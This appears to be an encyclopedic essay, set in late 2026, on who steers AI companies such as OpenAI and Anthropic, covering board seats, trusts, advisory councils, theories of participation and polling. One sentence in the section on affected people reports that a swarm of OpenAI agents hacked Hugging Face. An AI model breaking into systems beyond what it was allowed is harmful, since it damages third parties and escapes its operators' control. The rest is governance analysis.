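# Who should steer AI research institutions: policymakers, consumer advocates and technology executives

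## What steering AI research means and who does it now

An AI research institution is a company, nonprofit or public body that decides what advanced artificial intelligence research to do and pays for it. The best known are American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, the parent of Google; and Meta, the parent of Facebook. Steering one means holding power over its money, leadership, research agenda or decisions about what to release. Since OpenAI's launch in 2015, critics have complained that technology founders, executives and investors hold this power. They say that policymakers (current elected or appointed officials, including regulators) and consumer advocates (people whose job is to represent a product's users, independently of its makers) have little formal part in it.

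Counting who sits on the boards is a partial test of the complaint, but it can mislead because a board seat, a place on an advisory panel and a large shareholding carry quite different powers.

### Four powers over an institution

AI research requires money and computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anyone who supplies money on that scale can attach conditions to it or decline to supply more.

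A large stake does not by itself bring control. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that after the company reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and other investors and current and former employees together held 47%. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the structure, held only 26% but appoints all of the company's directors.

An organisation's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within a week. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and employees whom the company could not replace with bringing him back. The directors had the legal right to hold out, but the company might then have lost most of its staff. So the people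 who supply money, computing power and skilled labour can sometimes undo a board's lawful decisions, and any plan to put outsiders on boards has to account for that.

Outsiders probably have the least influence over the choice of research projects. Executives and research heads usually choose projects one at a time, and a board sees these choices later, as part of a budget or strategy. The choices can be major. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Whether to pursue that goal is a decision about the research agenda, and it is a bigger question than most that reach a regulator.

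AI research is also steered when models are released. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board reviews the company's models and can require fixes or delays before release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). This power is real but comes late, because by the time a model reaches the committee, the company has already paid for it and built it, and its own staff may already be using it.

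### Five degrees of say

People can have more or less say over each of these four matters. The standard way of thinking about this comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, an American specialist in citizen participation. Federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods required city halls to involve residents, and Arnstein had noticed that almost anything counted as "involvement". Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials pretend to involve residents while trying to manage them. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because residents may hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they said. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer any power to residents.

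A simpler scale of five degrees is enough for AI research institutions: information, consultation, consent, a vote, and control. Each already exists at OpenAI or Anthropic.

One way to steer AI research is through a right to information. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can elect most of its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the company's certificate of incorporation entitles the trust to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice is useful mainly because the trust can act on it through the directors it elects.

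Consultation also gives outsiders the right to speak. In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to gather views from "a wide range of stakeholders" and make recommendations on its charitable giving. Its members were the labour leader Dolores Huerta, the foundation president and Apple director Monica Lozano, the former foundation head Robert Ross and the attorney Jack Oliver (Fortune, 2025). Few bodies attached to an AI company have included anyone like Huerta. But the commission advised on philanthropy, not on which research to pursue or which models to release, and the directors were free to ignore its advice. OpenAI wanted to convert itself into a for-profit company at the time, and according to Fortune the commission also helped to signal that the nonprofit would survive.

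A right of consent means that a decision cannot go ahead without the holder's agreement. Anthropic's trust, for example, owns a special share in the company, and converting it into ordinary stock requires the consent of both the trust and a large majority of the other shareholders. A veto like this lets its holder block changes but not initiate them.

A vote is a share in the decision, but it is easy to overrate because one director among eleven can lose every time. Arnstein described this problem on city boards that seated a few hand-picked residents whom the other members could outvote, and she classed the practice as placation. A veto over one important matter may therefore be worth more than a vote on everything, so the middle of the scale is not a strict ranking.

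Control is the power to decide alone or to replace those who decide. The OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI because it can remove any of the company's directors at any time. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control that company in practice, through a special class of share that will let them largely run it as long as enough of them stay.

One person can hold several roles with different degrees of power at the same time. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is a voting member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and chairs the committee that can delay a release. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

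### OpenAI's launch and who was missing from it

The complaint about who steers AI research dates back to the founding of OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015 to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) listed nine backers who had together committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the first few years. Six were individuals: Altman and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups; Elon Musk of Tesla; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; the investor Peter Thiel; and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe. The other three were Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm.

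Altman and Musk were OpenAI's co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher formerly at Google, directed the research. The five outside advisers were all computer scientists.

Higginbotham (2015) responded the same day in a Fortune article, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*. She welcomed the new body but questioned "the lack of participation from people outside the tech bubble". She wanted it to include people from Washington, and social justice activists who believed that algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly. She argued that programmers build their own assumptions into software without noticing, so a narrow group will produce systems that fit the world as that group imagines it. She contrasted the new body with the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which started in London that same Friday and was inviting activists, lawyers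 and philosophers to join technologists in the discussion.

A company could answer this argument about blind spots by hiring more varied staff, so it does not show that outsiders need a vote. A stronger reason for concern emerged a few days later, when Altman talked to the same reporter about how OpenAI would work. In *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI* (Higginbotham, 2015), he said it was too soon to list research priorities. He also said that Tesla would make its data available to OpenAI's researchers, and that he would try to arrange the same with start-ups that passed through Y Combinator. The co-chairs were also donors, they ran companies that might supply data, and they could still set the research agenda.

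Altman seems to have seen the difficulty early. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces a message from earlier in 2015 in which he suggested structuring a project so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and said it would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Nonprofit ownership does not settle who chooses the nonprofit's directors, but he had an answer to that a year later.

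The answer appeared in Tad Friend's October 2016 *New Yorker* profile of Altman, titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky, 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). Marcus gives the fuller wording in *Sam Altman, then and now*. Altman said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect the members of a "new governance board". He added that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people (he used a ruder word) got to decide what happened to him.

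The quotation is genuine, but Altman gave no date or method of election and did not say what the board would govern. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* interprets him as meaning a board for AI in general, and describes OpenAI as "looking for" a way to do it, which is weaker than planning one. Still, an elected board with real authority would have given the public a vote, and perhaps control, and no AI company has since offered anything close.

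Altman's later version was more modest. In an interview that The New Atlantis quotes, he imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a document on what AI systems should and should not do, which developers would follow. The public would no longer vote, governments would act on its behalf, and the companies would keep their own boards.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, compared the 2016 remark with the company's May 2024 announcement of a new safety committee that included Altman, and asked what had happened to the wide swaths of the world. Thorbecke had already raised a similar complaint after Altman was dismissed and returned in 2023. The board's only women left it when he came back, and Thorbecke pointed out in *OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives*, an analysis for CNN, that three wealthy white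 men now oversaw the company.

### Who holds the seats in late 2026

OpenAI's board has grown considerably since then, and Anthropic has built a structure meant to address the same concern, so the old criticism needs rechecking. The table groups the members of both companies' governing bodies by occupation, alongside the first members of the US President's council of science advisers.

The rules are these:

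- Each person counts once, under the post for which he or she is best known, whether current or past.
- A current government job overrides that rule and makes someone a sitting official.
- Investors and bankers count with technology executives.
- Heads of charities and think tanks have a column to themselves, because running a charity is different from representing the people who use AI. The last column is for those whose job is to speak for consumers or for some other part of the public.
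- Vacant seats do not count.

| Body and date | Members | Technology or finance executive | Other executive or company lawyer | Academic | Sitting official | Former official | Head of a charity or think tank | Consumer or civil society advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board, September 2026 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic board, 7 October 2026 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
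| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 21 October 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| President's science council, first members, March 2026 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alphabet and Meta are not in the table. Their founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, own shares with extra votes that have long let them decide who sits on the board. The other directors' occupations are a weaker guide to who steers the company when one or two people can replace them all.

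The six technology and finance executives at the OpenAI Foundation are Altman; the chair, Bret Taylor, who runs the AI start-up Sierra; Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora; the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi; David Vélez, who heads the bank Nubank; and Robin Vince, who heads the bank BNY. The foundation added Vélez and Vince in July 2026. Nicole Seligman was general counsel of Sony. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist, ran the Gates Foundation, the health and development charity. Kolter is the academic, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, is the former official.

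The one sitting official is Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement gives him a seat only on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and makes him a non-voting observer at the company. It also says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The arrangement therefore gives OpenAI the benefit of what he learned in government without giving the government a say in OpenAI through him. He also led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. If "policymaker" means only someone who makes or enforces rules, the count in that column should be zero.

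Christiano's seat on the safety committee still matters because the committee has power over releases. He sits on it with Kolter, Nakasone and D'Angelo, so the Foundation's board members from outside business are concentrated there. Kolter and Christiano are only non-voting observers on the company's own board, which oversees strategy and budgets. Every other member of the Foundation's board votes on both boards. Inside Philanthropy reports that this overlap worries watchdog groups, since the Foundation exists partly to hold the company to its mission.

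Anthropic's board has fewer kinds of people on it. Ordinary shareholders elect Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders, and holders of preferred shares, the kind that investors buy, elect Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust elects the other three: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell. Anthropic describes Liddell as a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who was also deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, so some readers may count him as a former official rather than an executive.

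When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. That majority ended when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

The trust's membership is very different from the board's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists its members as Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. Bernanke could also be counted as an academic, since Anthropic (2026) notes that he spent more than two decades as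 an academic economist before entering government. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an executive at Anthropic.

No one on the trust is a technology or finance executive, but all three directors it has placed on the board made their names as senior executives of large companies. Bernanke and Stubbs joined the trust after those appointments, so the current trustees may choose differently. Still, the pattern suggests that changing who appoints a board doesn't necessarily change the sort of person appointed. Trustees who want a director able to oversee a very large company will naturally turn to people who have run one.

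The 2015 complaint is out of date in one respect, because people from outside management now hold many of the seats. OpenAI classed every director on its board after the 2025 reorganisation, except Altman, as independent, and none of Anthropic's trustees owns a share in the company. But these outsiders mostly have the same kinds of background as management. Of the 21 people on the three company bodies, 11 are technology or finance executives, one works for a government and none represents consumers. Classifying Liddell or Bernanke differently would still leave no consumer representatives. Shah comes closest, since his charity works on access to health care, but he does not sit on the trust on behalf of patients or Claude users.

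### The executives who advise the government

Companies also influence public research policy. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommends science policy to the White House and reviews research programmes that span several federal agencies. Its role is only advisory, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports. In March 2026 the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* named the first 13 members. They include Zuckerberg, Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and the venture investor Marc Andreessen.

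Twelve of the 13 are executives, and the other is John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The table leaves out the co-chairs, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the President's adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office.

Earlier councils had a different balance of academics and industry members. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counts seven academic scientists and six people from industry in Trump's first term. President Biden's council had 19 academics among its 28 members. Apart from the two that Trump appointed, every council since 2001 has had at least ten academics. The current balance may change because the President can name up to 11 more members.

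Critics of the list focused on the sciences it left out. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it included no biologists. Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, was less surprised, since a council's membership has usually reflected the president's priorities, and this president's are AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Counting members by occupation also slightly understates the executives' technical knowledge. Su and the heads of two nuclear energy start-ups all have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though they also have close ties to the industry that the advice concerns.

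In 2024 the Biden administration brought together a wider mix of policymakers, advocates and executives when the Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its job was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. According to TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, the board had 23 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services and the leaders of civil liberties organisations. The governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle were also members.

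Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, objected that no one on the board came from a smaller AI company. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, thought that the large companies were "actually making the rules" for themselves across federal AI policy. He was describing a government that had passed no binding law and relied on the companies' goodwill. A more balanced board would not have changed that, because the board could only advise and the department could remove its members at any time. In January 2025, under the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

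## The arguments for and against outside representatives

An outside representative is anyone with a formal say in an institution who is not one of its executives, investors or employees. People who want more of them at AI companies cite fairness to those at risk, what insiders overlook, companies' incentives and the need for public consent. Opponents doubt that outsiders would know enough or move fast enough, or that a seat would give them real power. Several of these arguments are sound but support something other than a seat, such as a law or a survey.

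### The people who bear the risks

The argument from fairness starts with what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Decisions about advanced AI affect nearly everyone, so by this principle nearly everyone should have a say in them. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the principle is appealing because people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "right to AI" in *Position* and apply the principle to systems that already influence who gets a loan, who gets into university and what political content people see.

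A company's research can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) lists this among the breaches that put pressure on the US government to act.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, worked out how far the principle reaches. He began with the problem that a democracy cannot vote on who its voters are, because that vote would already need voters. Most countries use nationality to decide, which makes some sense because people who share a territory and a history tend to affect one another. Since this reasoning rests on shared interests, Goodin based the electorate on those interests instead of nationality. He thought this was better than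 giving a say only to the people a law binds. A fishing quota, for instance, binds only the fishermen of the country that sets it, but it affects foreign fishermen too.

Goodin then had to decide whose interests count. He included everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect, because who is actually affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Someone also has to choose which decisions come up for a vote, and almost any decision could, so the group grows further. Ideally, he concluded, the principle would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

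Nobody could run a world like that, and it would leave no room for private life or for a business to manage its own affairs. Goodin's practical alternative was a body of international law under which people could claim compensation for harm. In a later paper, *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he accepted that an ideal democracy might not limit who votes, but argued that it should limit what they vote on. Other theorists look for a narrower principle. Warren's version covers only decisions that "significantly affect my life", and Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* examines whether people should get more votes on the decisions that affect them most.

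With a threshold like Warren's, the argument is convincing for a few large decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help criminals break into computers, but weak for ordinary research projects. It also leaves open what form people's say should take. Voters who elect a legislature that regulates AI companies already have a say, and courts could award Goodin's compensation without any outsider joining a board. But national regulation can leave out people in other countries. The political theorists Fung and Gray describe people whose interests a decision profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to influence it, because democracies are organised by territory. Someone in Kenya who uses ChatGPT, for example, has no vote for the US Congress.

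### What insiders miss and what they ignore

The 2015 complaint about OpenAI's founders was partly about blind spots. People often need to know something about the lives of those affected by a harm to notice it. The people who run AI companies have similar backgrounds, so they will probably miss harms that others would see. Mushkani and colleagues draw on the writer Jane Jacobs, who criticised city planners in 1961 for disregarding what residents knew about their own neighbourhoods. They add that AI models generalise from very large datasets, in which minority values and customs can disappear.

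A company can find most of its blind spots without giving outsiders power, by hiring more widely, surveying its users and testing its products on different groups. A good survey would probably reveal more about the lives of hundreds of millions of users than one consumer representative on a board would know. Blind spots are therefore a reason for research and consultation, and a reason to give outsiders a vote only if companies hear about harms and then do nothing.

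There is some reason to expect that. Company leaders are rewarded for serving shareholders, so they will tend not to protect other people when doing so would cost shareholders money. The best evidence is in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, by two Harvard legal scholars, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021). The paper criticises "stakeholderism", the idea that company leaders should use their own judgement to look after employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders.

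Bebchuk and Tallarita examined directors' pay at 20 large American companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. In 2018 shares made up 56% of the average outside director's pay. No company said it considered the interests of customers, employees or communities in setting that pay, and only shareholders can vote directors out.

Directors have mostly acted in line with these incentives. In the 1980s and 1990s, most US states passed laws that let directors consider groups other than shareholders when a buyer wanted the company. Bebchuk and Tallarita studied sales under these laws and found that directors rarely negotiated any protection for those groups, and that the few pledges they obtained were vague and could not be enforced by the beneficiaries. Colin Mayer of Oxford University suggested that this simply reflected the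 pro-shareholder attitudes of the time. But directors did no better in the most recent sales, which took place amid much talk of stakeholders.

AI companies differ somewhat from those 20. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, though the nonprofit's stake is worth more when the company does well. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Still, asking for a rule that binds every company is much easier than bearing a cost that rivals avoid, so the argument about incentives seems largely right. But Bebchuk and Tallarita use it to argue for laws, regulations and taxes that change what companies find profitable, and it supports those more directly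 than it supports seats for outside representatives.

### Public consent and the polls

Another argument for outside representatives is practical. AI companies need land, electricity and political goodwill, and a hostile public can take these away. Decisions the public has accepted will last longer, so companies should bring the public in early.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, shows that public hostility is a real problem for AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Claims Journal reports that many candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion. It is less clear that outside representatives would help. Much of the anger was about electricity prices, and a consumer advocate on OpenAI's board would not lower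 anyone's bill. People with a real say might also use it to refuse new data centres. Companies have good reason to care what the public thinks, but this doesn't show that a seat on the board would change anyone's mind.

Advocates of giving more people a say often cite polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 US adults on 24–27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

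Other polls found a similar public mood. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The survey ran on 24–28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey that also found distrust of large technology companies in both parties.

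A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites these figures without giving the exact questions or the sample. The second figure is hard to interpret because people who object only to data centres may have agreed to the combined pause. A Quinnipiac poll distinguished a halt from a slowdown, and found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who say yes to a pause might choose something milder if a pollster offered it.

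None of these questions was about who should sit on a board. A safety rule limits a company from outside, whereas a director shares responsibility for what the company does. Someone who distrusts AI executives might want strict rules but expect a regulator who joined the board to soon adopt the executives' views. A group of engineers with no consumer representative could write the independent standards that 86% of people want. People can also want regulation without trusting politicians to handle it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

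A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters came closer to asking who should decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a leading target of the AI industry during his unsuccessful run for Congress. Few people are likely to side with billionaires against the public, and a public decision could mean a law, a referendum or a seat on a board.

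The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, although that share had more than doubled since December. Politicians can read these polls as permission to regulate, but they offer very little evidence about how companies should choose their directors.

### Technical knowledge and time

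The most common objection to outsiders is that most regulators and consumer advocates lack the technical knowledge to choose research projects well. They would therefore either choose badly or defer to the staff they are supposed to check.

If that disqualified people from boards, it would disqualify many current directors, such as the bank chiefs at OpenAI. Companies evidently think intelligent people can oversee research they couldn't do themselves. Many of the largest decisions are also about values. Austin quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to use it. An engineer can estimate how likely those bad things are, but technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many of them other people should accept.

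The worry about deference is more serious, because an outsider who depends on management for every briefing will find it hard to disagree. Mushkani and colleagues, who strongly favour participation, accept that the need for technical oversight may limit it in high-stakes fields. This is a strong objection to letting outsiders pick individual projects, but for decisions about acceptable risk it is mainly a reason to give them their own expert staff and a right to see test results.

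The objection about speed is that outsiders should not be able to hold up research, because a company that stops to deliberate may lose its lead to a less careful company or a Chinese one. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because of China, and 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. In the same poll, 81% put safety before innovation. As Claims Journal points out, it is unclear how people would choose between safety and beating China.

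How much an outsider delays work depends on his or her powers. A director who votes on the budget at a scheduled meeting causes almost no delay, while a panel that must approve every release might add weeks. The objection is stronger against vetoes at single companies than against regulation, because a veto slows only one company while a law slows all its domestic rivals equally. However, an American law wouldn't slow a Chinese competitor. Some delays are useful, for example when they give testers time to find a dangerous flaw.

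### Whom a director answers to

An old objection to broad mandates is that they make directors less accountable. Shareholders can judge and replace directors who must serve only shareholders, but directors who must also serve customers, workers and society can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of these groups.

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that stakeholderism, as its supporters usually propose it, gives customers and workers no vote and no right to sue. It loosens directors' accountability to shareholders and puts nothing in its place. Managers have often found this useful, and for at least four decades some of their advisers have cited the interests of employees and communities when opposing rules that would make directors easier to replace. Bebchuk and Tallarita also cite a large body of research finding that companies with more protected leaders tend to perform worse, which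 leaves less wealth for everybody.

Letting other groups elect directors would seem to solve the problem, but Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that it would work:

- Someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets, and a group without a seat might get no attention at all.
- Customers are scattered, often uninformed and always changing, so it is hard to see how they would hold an election.
- Shareholders keep directors loyal through share-based pay and the threat of replacement, and customers have nothing similar.
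- A majority could ignore any one group's directors, and a board of people with conflicting aims could end in deadlock.

These are serious problems, but the complaint about answering to everyone applies to some outsiders more than others. It fits Anthropic's directors fairly well, because the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The complaint does not fit a director whom a single consumer organisation appoints and can remove, since that director answers to the organisation. Such an appointment would also avoid an election among millions of customers, though the organisation might not represent them well.

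The argument also assumes that shareholders can now hold directors to account. Ordinary shareholders have little of this power to lose at companies like Meta and Alphabet, where founders have control through special shares. But those founders can replace the whole board, so they can also overrule an outsider on it, and a single seat would achieve less there than at an ordinary company.

### Seats in place of rules

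Some critics of outside seats want more control over companies and worry that seats will make it harder to achieve. A seat reassures the public, but one representative among many directors can rarely change a decision. The company then looks accountable while behaving as before, and the pressure for stronger measures fades. Arnstein calls this "placation". Mushkani and colleagues use a newer term, "participation-washing", for inviting people in without giving them power or following up on what they say.

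Bebchuk and Tallarita make a similar prediction about stakeholderism. They looked at five large environmental organisations that together spend more than $500 million a year and employ more than 2,000 people. Such groups can try to persuade companies to behave better or persuade lawmakers to compel them. The more the groups expect companies to improve on their own, the less they will push for new laws, which Bebchuk and Tallarita think achieve far more. This prediction is plausible, but it isn't based on a measured effect.

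There is firmer evidence that companies make promises mainly for show. In 2019 the Business Roundtable's chief executives committed to serving all stakeholders. Most signed without asking their boards for approval before or afterwards, and their companies' governance guidelines mostly continued to put shareholders first.

Something similar happened in AI policy on 29 September 2026, when AI executives agreed after a White House lunch to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. Claims Journal describes these measures as a substitute for new federal rules. The agreement shows how a promise can take the place of a law, but it doesn't show that giving outside representatives a seat would have the same effect.

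The trade-off also matters less if no law is coming. Austin thinks deadlock in Congress makes strong federal oversight unlikely, so an outside director may be better than nothing. The argument therefore counts heavily against advisory panels and lone directors, which a company can easily tolerate. It counts much less against a representative who can block a release, because that power changes what the company can do, whether or not it improves the company's image.

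### Advocates, officials and the people they leave out

Consumer advocates speak for users, but AI also affects people who don't use it, people in other countries and people not yet born. A board that added only consumer advocates would therefore leave many of the people AI affects without a representative.

The interests of people who use AI can conflict with those of people who live near data centres. Boudreau found that a majority of Americans used AI at least once a day, while an overwhelming share disliked data centres. Cheap and plentiful AI is good for someone who relies on a chatbot, but it may mean higher electricity prices for a family living near a data centre. A consumer advocate who does the job well might push a company towards lower prices at that family's expense. A panel chosen by lottery, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore favours, could include both groups.

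No method of selecting representatives can include future people. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this is no problem for the all-affected principle, because nothing we do now can affect particular people who will live several generations from now. He acknowledges that this is a minority view. Even if he is right, the next generation or two would still have interests at stake and no vote.

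This objection is a reason not to treat one consumer seat as representation of the public. It does not justify the current boards, because executives do not represent foreigners or future people either.

Public officials can claim a broader mandate, but in autumn 2026 the US government was less cautious than the AI companies, even though people who want officials on boards usually assume they would be more cautious. Austin recounts that Trump warned the companies not to slow down and threatened to use "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against any that did. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several of the companies for possible harm to consumers, but one of its officials said, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." Trump soon put the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson,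 on a new federal AI task force.

An official on a company's board that autumn might therefore have argued for going faster while the chief executive wanted to slow down. Elected governments are entitled to choose speed, and a later one might choose differently. But this government wanted speed when 64% of Americans thought AI was already moving too fast, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Anyone who wants outsiders on boards to make AI safer can't count on officials to do that. The case for including officials has to rest on their democratic mandate, which is a weaker argument when they disagree with most of the public.

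Austin argues in an October 2026 article that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions of enormous consequence in private meetings. She writes that nobody elected Altman to decide which risks the world should accept, and that the officials who could restrain him have their own political reasons to want speed. She also doubts that any government agency will supervise the safety body the companies are setting up. She concludes that AI governance must at a minimum be representative, transparent and accountable.

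Her account of the problem is persuasive, especially about the secrecy. Her appeal to public opinion is weaker because it relies on polls about an issue that most voters rank low. Her three conditions also do not require seats on company boards, since a regulator that publishes its decisions and answers to an elected legislature could meet all of them. Appointing a consumer advocate might not satisfy any of the conditions if a chief executive makes the choice and the panel is confidential.

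## Public-interest directors and government officials on boards

A public-interest director is a board member whose job is to represent the public rather than the shareholders. The United States has had such directors for two centuries, mostly at companies that did nationally important work with public help. Froomkin (1995), in *Reinventing the Government Corporation*, traces them from the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816, to the mortgage company Fannie Mae. They usually had too few votes to change a decision, and they rarely had legal guidance on what to do when the public's interests and the shareholders' conflicted.

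### How a reserved seat works

A law or a company's charter can reserve seats on the board and set who fills them. For example, U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962) provided for COMSAT, a private, profit-making company that would run the American part of a worldwide satellite network. The President nominated three of its 15 directors and the Senate confirmed them. Telephone companies and other communications carriers that owned shares elected six, and the remaining shareholders elected the other six.

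Whoever nominates a director largely decides what sort of person gets the seat. If the chief executive nominates the public's director, that director is another of management's choices. The power of removal matters as much, because directors who can lose their seats for disagreeing have a reason not to disagree. At the Second Bank of the United States, the President could remove the five directors he had appointed but not the 20 whom private shareholders had elected. That kept the five answerable to the government, but it also meant that any new president could remove them. COMSAT's presidential directors had a little more protection because they served three-year terms that ended in different years.

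Under company law, directors generally must serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever put them on the board. The law firm Honigman quotes a 1994 American Bar Association guide that applies this even to directors chosen by a union or creditor. But the firm adds that, in practice, the sponsor usually expects its director to speak for it.

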